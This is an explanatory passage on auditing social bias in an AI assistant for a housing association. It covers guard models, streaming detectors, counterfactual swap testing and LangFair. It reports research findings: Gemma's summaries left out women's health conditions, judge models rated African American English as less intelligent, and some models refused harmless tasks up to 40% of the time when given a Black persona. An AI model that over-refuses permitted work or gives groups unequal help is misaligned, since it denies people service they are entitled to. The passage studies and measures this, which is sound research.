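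Mentions of identity can also trigger flags. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on sentences from web pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 30% of the sentences that mentioned women, compared with 19% of those that mentioned men. The other two guards showed the same pattern. Students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91% of those the guards flagged.

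That 91% doesn't measure the rate of false flags on ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The gaps between groups also come from sentences that at least one other filter had already flagged. A higher flag rate for women doesn't by itself prove the guards are unfair to them, since web pages that mention women may contain more sexual or abusive content. Stranisci and colleagues would need the false positive rate for each group to separate these two explanations.

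*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the sentence fixed and changing only the group it names. Four language models classified the sentences as hateful or not, with an average accuracy across the two classes of at least 95%. Yet Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while the differences in misses for other groups could have been due to chance. The guards flagged ordinary mentions of women more often, whereas these classifiers were more likely to miss hatred of women. Although the two results come from different systems, they suggest that a team should measure both false alarms and misses for each group.

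Sabadin and colleagues give another reason to do so. They tested five systems in eleven languages and found that reporting only false positives could make a language that a system understood poorly look the most fairly treated. A detector that never flags anything in a language has no false positives there, but it also doesn't protect anyone who speaks it.

### Auditing the detector by group

Fairlearn and Aequitas can't audit the assistant's replies directly, but they can audit the detector, because its verdict is binary and the panel's judgement supplies the true label. The association needs one row per reply, with the panel's label, the detector's verdict and a group. The group can be the one the tenant who received the reply belongs to or one the reply mentions, and both are worth checking. If the association sampled flagged replies more heavily, it also has to include the sampling weights.

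Biased replies are harder to find in ordinary traffic than unbiased ones. If 1% of group B's replies are biased, people would have to read about 10,000 of them, chosen at random, to find 100 biased ones. Staff could instead write 100 biased test replies, each with one version about group A and another about group B. Like the sentences with swapped identities, these pairs would show whether the detector treats the same stereotype differently depending on its target. Staff may write cruder stereotypes than the assistant does, so the measured miss rates could be too low, but a difference in miss rates between the two versions would still be informative.

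Suppose the audit gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased replies | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) | 2.0 |
| Biased test replies | 100 | 100 | |
| Missed | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 1.0 |

Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is 0.05, which may look small, but Aequitas compares ratios, and the false-positive ratio is 2.0, far outside the band from 0.8 to 1.25. The ratio is more useful here because most flags are false alarms, so doubling the false positive rate nearly doubles the flag rate. The ratio's 95% interval is about 1.6 to 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

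The equal miss rates are less certain. If we treat the two sets of test replies as independent samples, the interval for the ratio of the miss rates is about 0.4 to 2.3, so the detector could still miss twice as much bias against one group as against the other. The association would need several hundred test pairs to be reasonably sure that it doesn't.

Kim and colleagues removed the dialect gap in NSFW-T by retraining it on equal amounts of text from each dialect. When they couldn't collect equal amounts, drawing training examples evenly from every combination of dialect and label gave most of the benefit. If the association has its own classifier, it could balance the groups in the same way and add the 200 wrongly flagged replies to group B to its training data as unbiased examples. It would then have to label a fresh sample to find out whether the gap had closed, because the classifier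 would have trained on the old one.

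## Running the detector before the user sees the text

Once the association knows how often its detector is wrong, it can decide when to run it. An asynchronous check on logged replies delays nobody and leaves time for a slower, more thorough model, but it finds bias only after the tenant has read the reply. An inline check can stop a biased reply before the tenant sees it, but it makes every tenant wait and will also stop some harmless replies.

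### The path of one reply

The TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator, an open-source program that runs on Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, is a documented example of an inline check. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes its steps. Suppose a tenant writes that black mould has come back in the bedroom. An input detector checks the message, and if it flags it, the tenant gets a warning and the language model never receives the text. Otherwise, the model writes a reply, and the orchestrator holds it while an output detector checks it. If the output detector flags the reply, the tenant gets a warning instead of the reply. Otherwise, the orchestrator sends the reply.

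The example configuration sets the detector's threshold at 0.5 and gives it the whole document at once. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails*, the orchestrator doesn't support smaller units, so the tenant sees nothing until the model has finished writing.

The input check could harm a housing association's tenants. The detector in Misiura and colleagues' example looks for hate and profanity, so it might block a message from a tenant who swears about a gas leak or quotes a slur that a neighbour shouted at her. If the system labelled messages as urgent or routine only after that check, nobody would learn that a blocked message was urgent. The association should label every message before any detector can block it, and pass blocked messages to staff.

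The orchestrator can export traces and metrics, but both are off by default. The association needs to log each draft, because staff can't judge whether a block was right without reading the blocked text. It also needs to log the detector's score, the action taken and the delay.

Red Hat now calls the orchestrator a legacy feature and recommends NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. Its September deployment guide, *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* (Red Hat, 2026), describes a similar setup with an added endpoint that checks text without generating any. The association could send each draft to this endpoint and choose its own response to a flag, or use the endpoint to check yesterday's log.

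The documentation includes a sample policy that a language model uses to decide whether to block a reply. Race is the only protected attribute in the policy, so the association would have to add the stereotypes it cares about. The policy does give the model the tenant's message along with the reply, and a detector needs that message when the stereotype is in the question. Each check requires an extra model call.

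### Whole replies, clauses or tokens

An inline check can read the whole reply at once, or in pieces while the model is still writing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, estimated the delays by replaying stored replies. The average reply had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces of about ten tokens each, and their guard took 36 ms per check. They call the pieces sentences, but a piece also ends at a comma, so many are only clauses.

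The table applies those figures to a model that generates 80 tokens a second, with an assumed 5 ms per check for a guard that reads every token.

| What the detector reads | First words appear after | Reply is complete after | Checks per reply | What the tenant may have read before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply, before display | 2.04 s | 2.04 s | 1 | Nothing |
| Whole reply, after display | 0.01 s | 2.00 s | 1 | Everything |
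| Each clause, before display | 0.16 s | 2.04 s | 16 | All earlier clauses |
| Each token, before display | 0.02 s | 2.01 s | 160 | All earlier tokens |

Checking clauses is this fast only if the model writes the next clause while the guard checks the previous one. If the model pauses for each check, the 16 checks add 576 ms. With the overlap, only the final check adds delay, as long as writing a clause takes longer than checking it. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes clauses faster than the guard can check them, and the added delay rises to about 100 ms. Yu and colleagues used an average check time, so a guard that is sometimes slow would cause longer pauses than their simulation shows.

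Token-level guards have less time to spare. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision on fast graphics processors, depending on the guard's size. An 8-billion-parameter model on the same hardware generated a token every 9.8 ms, so the largest guard could only just keep up.

By default, OpenAI's guardrails library finishes every check before it shows any output, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, but with streaming switched on, the text goes to the user immediately. AWS defaults to synchronous mode and also offers an asynchronous one.

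When streaming is on, NeMo Guardrails checks text in chunks of 200 tokens and, by default, sends each chunk to the user before checking it (NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*). A typical 160-token reply would fit into one chunk, so the user would see all of it before the check began. In longer replies, each check includes only 50 tokens from the previous chunk, so the detector might receive a stereotype without the sentence that rejects it. NVIDIA says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give a check more context, while chunks of 128 reduce the delay.

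The association probably doesn't need to check text in pieces, because recipients see an email only once it's finished, and two seconds is a tolerable wait in a chat window. Checking in pieces makes more sense for long answers or for a voice assistant, where silence is awkward.

### Why bias is hard to judge early

A slur is usually recognisable as soon as it appears, but a stereotype often takes a whole sentence, and the words that follow can reverse its meaning. Suppose the assistant writes, "Some people say that tenants from your community never report repairs, but our records show the opposite." With Yu and colleagues' way of splitting text, the guard has to classify the words up to the comma before it receives the rejection. If it flags them, it stops a reply that defends the tenant.

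Bias can also appear late in a sentence. "The engineer will explain the new boiler controls on Thursday, or he can show your husband if that's easier" is harmless for most of its length. By the time a token-level guard reaches "husband", the tenant has already seen the start of the sentence, including the appointment. Yu and colleagues note that a system can't withdraw text it has already released. The association would then have to write an ending that fits what the tenant has read, but it could have replaced the whole reply if it had held it back.

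### Detectors that read unfinished replies

A detector trained only on complete texts does badly on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete replies and then used it to judge replies token by token. It wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless replies, and its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless replies, fell from 93 to 79.

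The paper's own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), reached 97 at the same size. It scores each new token and stops the reply at the k-th token whose score passes a threshold. During training, a second scorer rates the complete reply, and SCM is penalized when that rating indicates harm but no token has a high score. This trains the token scorer to predict the rating of the complete reply.

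With k set to 4, SCM read on average 18% of a reply's tokens. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, and recall fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users. However, 44% of the replies in their dataset were harmful. If 0.5% of the association's replies were biased, the setting that gave 98% precision would give about 24%, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

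SCM's training labels also seem poorly suited to bias. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This method works tolerably for instructions on hacking an email account. In the mould reply, however, it would label "households", "windows" and "shut" as harmful, which also appear in ordinary replies about draughts. A high k wouldn't help much either, because the tenant could read most of the stereotype before the fourth flagged word.

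SentGuard, a detector by Yu and colleagues, runs at the end of each clause and checks all the text written so far. They trained it on complete replies and then on replies cut off at different points. On one benchmark, adding the cut-off replies raised the share of unsafe replies it caught within two clauses from 61% to 89%. Across five benchmarks, the average was 90.5%.

SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies at some point, which would be about 3,700 a day for the association. Repeated checks make such errors more likely. If a detector had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each of 16 independent checks, it would stop 1 − 0.995^16, or 7.7%, of safe replies. Guards designed for complete text can do much worse on partial text. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95 on complete replies in Yu and colleagues' own test set, but flagged 45% of the safe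 ones when it read them clause by clause.

Kavumba and colleagues train their detector, StreamGuard, to forecast. For an unfinished reply, they have four language models write four continuations each, and a safety judge scores every completed version from 0 to 1. The training target is the average:

v = (1/16) × (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆)

Suppose the assistant has written "Families on your estate usually". If 12 sampled continuations are about bin collections and score 0, while 4 are stereotypes and score 1, the target is their average, 0.25. If 12 were stereotypes and 4 were about bin collections, the target would be 0.75, and StreamGuard might stop a reply that was going to be about bins. Forecasting is less risky for "To build a bomb, first you must", because nearly every direct continuation is harmful.

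In a test on 813 unsafe replies, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. The test counted any flag before the end of that sentence as on time, even if nothing harmful had appeared yet. StreamGuard stopped a reply only after two unsafe predictions in a row. Its false positive rate was 4.5% on harmless replies that resembled unsafe ones.

Some detectors stop too early. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies. SCM and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, both trained on labels for individual tokens, tended to stop well before that point. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the detectors reacting to suspicious words before the context is clear. SCM's 18% may therefore partly reflect premature stops, which look like successes when the rest of the reply is harmful.

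Fang and colleagues' alternative needs no token labels. It combines a guard trained on complete texts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features. The method selects the features, typically 32, that best separate safe from unsafe samples, and stops a reply when their weighted sum passes a threshold. Its stopping points were close to the human marks. Its average F1 on replies was 84, compared with 77 for the best streaming rival, but the lead came almost entirely from one of three benchmarks, and on another it was three points behind. The unsafe words in the 300 replies were also easy to locate, which is seldom true of a stereotype.

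None of these four papers shows how accurately its detector finds social bias. Yu and colleagues include bias in a broad category of unethical acts and give no separate result for it. Li and colleagues report a "social bias" score, but for the answers of another model they trained with SCM's help. Fang and colleagues' breakdown covers violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning. Before using a streaming detector, the association could cut its own labelled replies at every clause and record where the detector first flags each one.

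### What to do with a flagged reply

The orchestrator answers every flag with a warning, which is a poor reply to someone with mould in the bedroom. The association has other options:

| Action | What a wrong flag costs | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag and send the reply | Nothing for the tenant | Mild problems, such as a cold tone, or a detector still on trial |
| Rewrite the flagged sentence | A short delay, and perhaps a lost detail | One bad sentence in a useful reply |
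| Generate a new reply | A few seconds | Frequent flags with low precision |
| Block and send a fixed message | The tenant gets no real answer | Severe bias and a nearly certain flag, such as a slur |
| Hold for a member of staff | Hours of waiting, and staff time | Severe bias and a doubtful flag |

More drastic actions require higher precision. If p is the precision, the share of flags that are correct, withholding flagged replies is worthwhile when showing a biased reply is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as withholding a harmless one. This threshold is 3 for the small classifier, whose precision is 25%. It falls to 0.7 after the larger model has confirmed the flags, which raises precision to about 60%. A team that considers showing a biased reply only twice as bad as withholding a harmless one should therefore withhold replies only after the second check.

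At the rates used earlier, the larger model confirms 1,210 flags a day, so holding each flagged reply for a two-minute staff review would take about 40 hours of work a day. Generating a new reply takes much less time, but the association shouldn't keep trying until one passes. Suppose an old leaflet on damp makes half of the assistant's drafts biased, and the detector has a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%. Then 10% of drafts are biased and pass, while 47.5% are unbiased and pass, so about one in six of the replies that tenants finally receive would be biased. It would be better to remove the leaflet from the prompt, try once more, and send the case to staff if the detector flags the second draft too.

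Rewriting works for the mould reply because the assistant can delete the sentence about "your community" and keep the details of Tuesday's inspection. The program should compare dates, times and phone numbers before and after the rewrite, because a polite reply with the wrong day would be worse for most tenants than the original.

### A delay budget

Suppose the association wants nearly all tenants to get a reply within three seconds and everyone within six. The assistant takes 300 ms to start and two seconds to write 160 tokens. The two-stage check then runs at the speeds assumed earlier. If the larger model confirms the flag, the assistant writes one new draft, which goes through the same checks.

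| Step | Not flagged | Flagged, then cleared | Flagged and confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2,300 ms | 2,300 ms | 2,300 ms |
| Small classifier | 17 ms | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Larger model | | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| New draft | | | 2,300 ms |
| Checks on the new draft | | | up to 617 ms |
| Total | 2,317 ms | 2,917 ms | up to 5,834 ms |
| Replies a day | 46,750 | 2,040 | 1,210 |

About 97.6% of tenants get their reply within three seconds, and the rest within six. The checks raise the average wait from 2.3 to about 2.4 seconds, but the average doesn't show that 1,210 tenants wait more than twice as long as the others.

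Using the larger model only on flagged replies also shortens queues. If 5,000 enquiries arrive at random times in the busiest hour, one copy of the larger model would need 3,000 of the 3,600 seconds to check every reply. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.5 seconds before each check starts. If the model checks only the flagged 6.5%, it is busy for 195 seconds and the average wait falls to about 0.02 seconds.

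### When the detector doesn't answer

A detector can time out or go offline, so the association has to decide in advance what happens to replies the detector fails to check. TrueFoundry, a company whose software manages traffic to AI models, offers three settings. "Enforce" blocks both flagged and unchecked replies. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks flagged replies but lets unchecked ones through. "Audit" logs without blocking anything. TrueFoundry advises customers to start with "Audit" and then move to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", so that a detector outage doesn't stop the whole application.

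The middle setting seems right for most of the association's replies. The association sends about 2,080 an hour, of which about 42 would be biased at a prevalence of 2%, so blocking everything during a one-hour outage would withhold more than 2,000 harmless replies. Outages are also most likely when traffic is heaviest, such as on the first freezing night of winter, when tenants most need an answer. The unchecked replies should go into a queue to be checked later, and staff can write to any tenant who received a biased one. The association also needs an alarm that counts unchecked replies, because the assistant appears to work normally when the detector fails in this way.

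A timeout at the larger model is different, because the small classifier has already flagged the reply. If the association can wait 1.1 seconds for a verdict, a flagged reply is still ready after about 3.4 seconds. If no verdict arrives by then, the association could send a fixed message that confirms the report, gives the emergency number and promises an answer from staff. For mild categories, it could send the draft and check it later, since most of the classifier's flags are wrong.

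### How blocking can treat groups unequally

A detector meant to protect group B can give group B worse service. In the detector's audit, the false positive rate was 5% for replies to group A and 10% for replies to group B. If every flagged reply waited four hours for staff review, false alarms would add an average of 12 minutes to group A's replies and 24 minutes to group B's. Yu and colleagues warn that guards may block too much if their training data are unbalanced across demographic groups or language styles. Input checks carry the same risk if they raise more false alarms on some dialects, as the image filter did.

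The same error rates do less harm if the association generates a new reply instead of holding the old one. A false alarm then delays the reply by at most about 3.5 seconds, and the average delay differs between the groups by less than 0.2 seconds. But the new reply may be less useful. If the detector flags the invitation to an Eid lunch and the second draft passes because it leaves the lunch out, the tenant gets a prompt, polite reply but isn't told about the event.

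## Finding bias that shows only when outputs are compared

A detector that checks each reply separately can't flag the one that leaves out the Eid lunch. It also can't flag either of the dripping-tap replies, one of which offers a plumber on Thursday and the other a link to a website. To find this kind of bias, a team has to know what the assistant would have written to somebody else. The team can find out through counterfactual testing, in which it changes one protected attribute in an input, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outputs.

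### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this method to records that London social workers had written about older people. Each record described one person's care needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite every record for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" while the needs stayed the same. Four models then summarised both versions of 617 records. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came out in 2024, and T5 and BART in 2019.

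Gemma's summaries used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure, although the two models are similar in size and age. A council that compared the two only on accuracy could easily have chosen Gemma.

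Individual pairs of summaries show the differences behind these counts. In one pair, a man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same record had a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, the man has a "complex medical history", poor mobility and no care package, while the woman is "independent" despite her limitations.

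Nothing in the woman's summary alone would lead a detector to flag it, because "health complications" is accurate and polite and makes no claim about women. Giving the detector the original record wouldn't help much, because every summary has to leave something out. The bias is visible only in the pattern of omissions across many pairs.

That pattern is hard to notice in a handful of summaries. Rickman ran each model with six length limits, producing 3,702 summaries per gender, so the 674 extra health words come to about one for every five or six summaries of men's records. Rickman argues that the wording might still lead care managers to judge a woman's needs as less urgent, but didn't test whether it changed anyone's decision.

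The test behind the health-word totals treats each word as a separate observation, even though one record produces six summaries that tend to repeat the same diagnosis, so the difference is probably less certain than it looks. For single words such as "unable", Rickman also required a second test that takes the record into account. About 400 synthetic case notes gave similar results, with differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men and found only 18 made-up diagnoses in all the summaries, so the difference came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions.

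Rickman's tests show that sentiment scores alone can mislead a team looking for bias. Before scoring the summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment programs on the original records and their gender-swapped versions. One gave significantly different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so Rickman rejected it. Had it scored the summaries, its own bias would have looked like the models' bias. The other two passed, but their scores were barely correlated (0.09). Both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, possibly because the women's summaries left out illnesses. A team that looked only at sentiment might have concluded that Gemma favoured women.

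### Building the pairs

The housing association can test its assistant in a similar way, starting with a random sample of real enquiries. Bouchard and colleagues argue that a test with unrelated prompts doesn't show how a system actually performs, because the instructions in a real system restrict what the model writes.

The next step is to swap the attribute. A program can do this with a word list, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes the rules it needs. The program has to replace all the terms in one pass, so that "men and women" becomes "women and men". It has to use the neighbouring words to choose whether "her" becomes "him" or "his". It also has to leave quotations, email addresses and phrases such as "White House" unchanged.

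Even with these rules, the program doesn't change names, and it swaps the gendered words for every person in the text. Suppose a tenant writes, "My husband says the boiler is leaking, but he can't reach the engineer." The program would turn the husband into a wife and leave the tenant's own name as it was. A language model can handle such cases, but it may make other changes too. It is also too expensive for the project in that paper, which swaps every response during training. The association has only a few hundred enquiries to swap, so it can use a language model and check the results carefully.

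Rickman used two safeguards that the association could copy. Llama 3 reproduced each record, which corrected typing errors, and then swapped the gender in the corrected copy, so that no correction appeared in only one version. Rickman then discarded any pair whose versions differed in sentence count or in words per sentence, apart from gendered words. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, had a language model check that each changed transcript kept its original meaning, and they retried any that failed up to three times.

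Some texts have no sensible counterpart. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, excludes 22 cases from its pairs because they involve pregnancy or conditions such as prostate problems. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence. If the association did the same, it would exclude enquiries from tenants who need to move away from a violent partner, where a bad reply could do more harm than almost anywhere else. Staff would have to review the replies to these enquiries directly.

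Tenants seldom mention their religion or a disability when they report a dripping tap, so there may be no word to swap. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead adds one phrase about the patient and compares the result with the model's answer to the original case. Any extra sentence might change the answer, so the association should also add a neutral sentence of similar length and see how much that changes. For medical cases, *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used a remark that a family member had come along to the appointment.

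The attribute also has to be irrelevant to the enquiry. A tenant who uses a wheelchair should get a different reply about a broken lift, so identical replies would be a failure. The association could test for disability bias with the enquiry about the dripping tap instead.

### Separating bias from chance

A language model usually replies differently each time it receives the same message. Suppose the assistant offers a specific appointment in 70% of its replies to an enquiry, whoever sends it. If the association generates one reply per version, only one of the two replies will offer an appointment in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, even without any bias. It should therefore generate several replies to each version and compare how many offer an appointment. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, which is why *EQUITRIAGE* measures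 how much the answers change between identical runs.

Models also react to harmless changes in wording, and generating more replies doesn't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues gave 919 medical exam questions to the model DeepSeek-R1 and changed the patient's gender. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference could easily be due to chance. A team that had tested only the gender swap would have reported a serious bias.

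In another test, on two Llama models, the swap had a larger effect than random variation between replies could explain in 14 of 24 comparisons. Twelve of those 14 were no longer significant when Yang and colleagues compared the swap's effect with the effect of rewording. The rewording should change about as much text as the swap does, because more rewording can change more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text rose from 5% to 60%.

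Suppose the association takes 400 enquiries and creates two versions of each, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. It generates five replies to each version and counts the version as getting an appointment if at least three replies offer one. It also rewords each group A version without changing the name, then generates and counts replies in the same way.

| Change to the group A version | Appointment lost | Appointment gained | Any change | Net loss |
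|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name changed to one typical of group B | 40 | 20 | 60 (15%) | 20 (5%) |
| Text reworded, same name | 29 | 27 | 56 (14%) | 2 (0.5%) |

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Changing the name alters the outcome hardly more often than rewording does. But after rewording, about as many tenants lose an appointment as gain one, while after the name change, 40 lose one and 20 gain one. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

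Yang and colleagues found a real example of this in short biographies of professors and nurses. When they changed a biography from male to female, the model Qwen3-32B shifted consistently towards "nurse". The shift was too small to change many answers, and the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did. The association's rule of three replies out of five can hide a difference in the same way. If one version gets an appointment in all five replies and the other in three, both count as getting one. Comparing the average share of replies that offer an appointment would show that difference.

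Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 models that grade call-centre workers, using 3,000 real transcripts. Across 13 kinds of change, such as to the worker's name, politeness or past scores, between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts changed. They report how often verdicts changed but not in which direction, and some verdicts would probably have changed after a harmless rewording too. Adding information about the worker's earlier performance had the largest effect, up to 16.4%, and is a plausible source of real bias. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

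Rickman didn't compare the results with rewording either, but random wording effects are less likely to explain them. Those effects should mostly cancel out over 617 records, whereas Gemma's summaries consistently gave more detail about men's health. The word "Mrs" may cause this difference, rather than anything Gemma associates with women, but women would get vaguer summaries either way. Yang and colleagues' test can also be too strict, because rewording a sentence may subtly change its meaning and inflate the baseline.

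Testing many features at once makes false findings more likely. If the association compares 20 features of its replies and accepts any result with a probability below 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.25%, so the appointment gap, at 1.3%, would not pass.

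The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Rickman used, is less strict. It sorts the results from the smallest probability to the largest and compares the first with a limit of 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of accepted results that are false findings. The appointment gap would pass if it were the sixth-smallest of the 20, because the limit there is 1.5%. Otherwise, the association could test that one question again on new enquiries without a correction. It would need about 470 pairs for an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size.

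The differences in tone that *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* reports look weaker given how many comparisons it made. It used 30 prompts, with one reply per identity, and compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models. If there were no real differences, about 11 of those 224 comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05. Among the largest gaps the paper lists, the smallest p-value is 0.012, for GPT-4 hedging its advice more to younger men than to older women. A Bonferroni correction would require about 0.0002. The paper describes its results as exploratory.

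### What LangFair measures

LangFair, a toolkit by Bouchard and colleagues, automates much of this work. A team supplies its own prompts, and LangFair searches them for words that refer to a protected group. If it finds any, it creates the swapped versions, generates replies to the original and swapped prompts, and calculates several measures. It can swap words for gender and race or ethnicity without further setup, but the team has to supply a word list for other attributes.

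| Measure | What it calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A classifier's score for each reply | Stereotypes in polite language, such as the mould reply |
| Stereotypes, by word counts | How often stereotypical words occur near words for a group | Replies that never name the group |
| Stereotypes, by classifier | A classifier's score for stereotyping | Two acceptable replies that offer different help |
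| Counterfactual sentiment | The difference in sentiment between paired replies | Facts missing from an equally friendly reply |
| Counterfactual similarity | How similar the paired replies are | Whether the difference matters, and whom it favours |

Only the last two measures in the table compare paired replies. The similarity measure is the stricter of the two, but its scores need careful interpretation. Suppose one tenant is told, "A plumber can come on Thursday between 9 and 11", and the other gets the same sentence with "Friday". A measure that counts shared words would rate the replies as nearly identical, although the second tenant waits a day longer. It would give a much lower score to a reply that offered the same Thursday visit in different words. The association would learn more from specific questions, such as how soon the appointment is and whether the reply includes the emergency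 number.

LangFair also has measures for recommendations and classification. The recommendation measures compare the lists a model gives different groups, which would suit the zip codes offered to home buyers. The classification measures cover error rates like those of the urgent label.

LangFair tests a use case on sampled prompts and doesn't monitor live traffic. If a staff member adds an old leaflet on damp to the assistant's documents, LangFair won't reveal the effect until somebody runs the test again. The test also has to include the assistant's instructions and any documents it normally retrieves. Otherwise, it measures the vendor's model rather than the association's assistant.

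Treating the test like any other software test is one way to make sure that somebody runs it again. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) define a fairness test by its purpose, the preceding conversation, the prompts, the model's settings and a minimum score, below which the test fails. The association could run a set of these tests before every change to the model, the instructions or the documents. Their score measures how similar the replies are in meaning, so staff would still need to read the replies in failed tests to see whether the differences matter.

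### OpenAI's study of user names

A language model can also compare the replies in each pair and judge whether the difference is harmful. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large-scale use of this method, studied whether ChatGPT replied differently to people with different names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, so the OpenAI researchers could replay the first message of a real chat with a different name. They tested six OpenAI models on 66 common tasks, from debugging code to writing stories, using names typical of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

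The researchers used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to judge whether giving the first reply in each pair to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. They didn't show it which reply had gone to which group, because when they did, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They also had it judge each pair in both orders, because the order can influence the verdict.

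Some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. Suppose a tenant's boiler has lost pressure, and the assistant sometimes explains how to reset it and sometimes suggests asking a relative for help. If it writes each reply half the time to everyone, a woman will be told to ask a relative while a man gets the explanation in 25% of pairs. The reverse will also happen in 25% of pairs. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

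net rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that match it in reverse

In this example, the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0. If the assistant told 60% of women and 40% of men to ask a relative, the rates would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the net rate would be 20%.

On a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, but rates differed widely between tasks. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a rate above 2% when it wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Open-ended tasks, which give a model more freedom, showed the most stereotyping. The association should also report its results by topic, since an average dominated by appointment bookings could hide a problem with advice on damp. A small test is unlikely to detect a rate of 0.1%. Eloundou and colleagues used 20,000 chats for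 the overall figure, whereas 400 pairs would usually contain no example.

The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's less closely. The researchers asked a diverse group of people to judge a sample of pairs. The correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Llama 3.1 405B, another judge the researchers tried, did about as well as GPT-4o on the first three comparisons and much better on the last, at 0.69. The association should therefore check several judges against its own staff's verdicts, separately for each attribute.

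Outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the chats are private. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, for example to compare stages of training. Eloundou and colleagues found that the models had been roughly 3 to 12 times as biased before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

A judge that sees two texts together can add bias of its own. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models rated the African American English tweets as less intelligent and less polite, among other things. The gap generally grew when the models saw both tweets at once, though some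 other Llama models didn't show this consistently. If the association tests how the assistant replies to different dialects, it should show the judge both replies alongside a single standard version of the enquiry, so that the judge can't react to the tenants' wording.

### Refusals that differ by group

If an assistant sends "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to one group more often than to others, that group gets less help, even though the sentence is polite and no bias detector should flag it. Refusals are easier to compare than most features of a reply because a team can count them for each version of a request.

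A mention of identity can by itself make a model wrongly refuse a harmless task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models harmless tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, and told them to answer as a person from a particular group. On average, the models refused 14.68% of the time, much more often than without such a role. When the role was a Black person, some models never refused, while others refused 40% of the time. The models were playing members of a group rather than serving them, so these figures don't show how often they would refuse a Black user.

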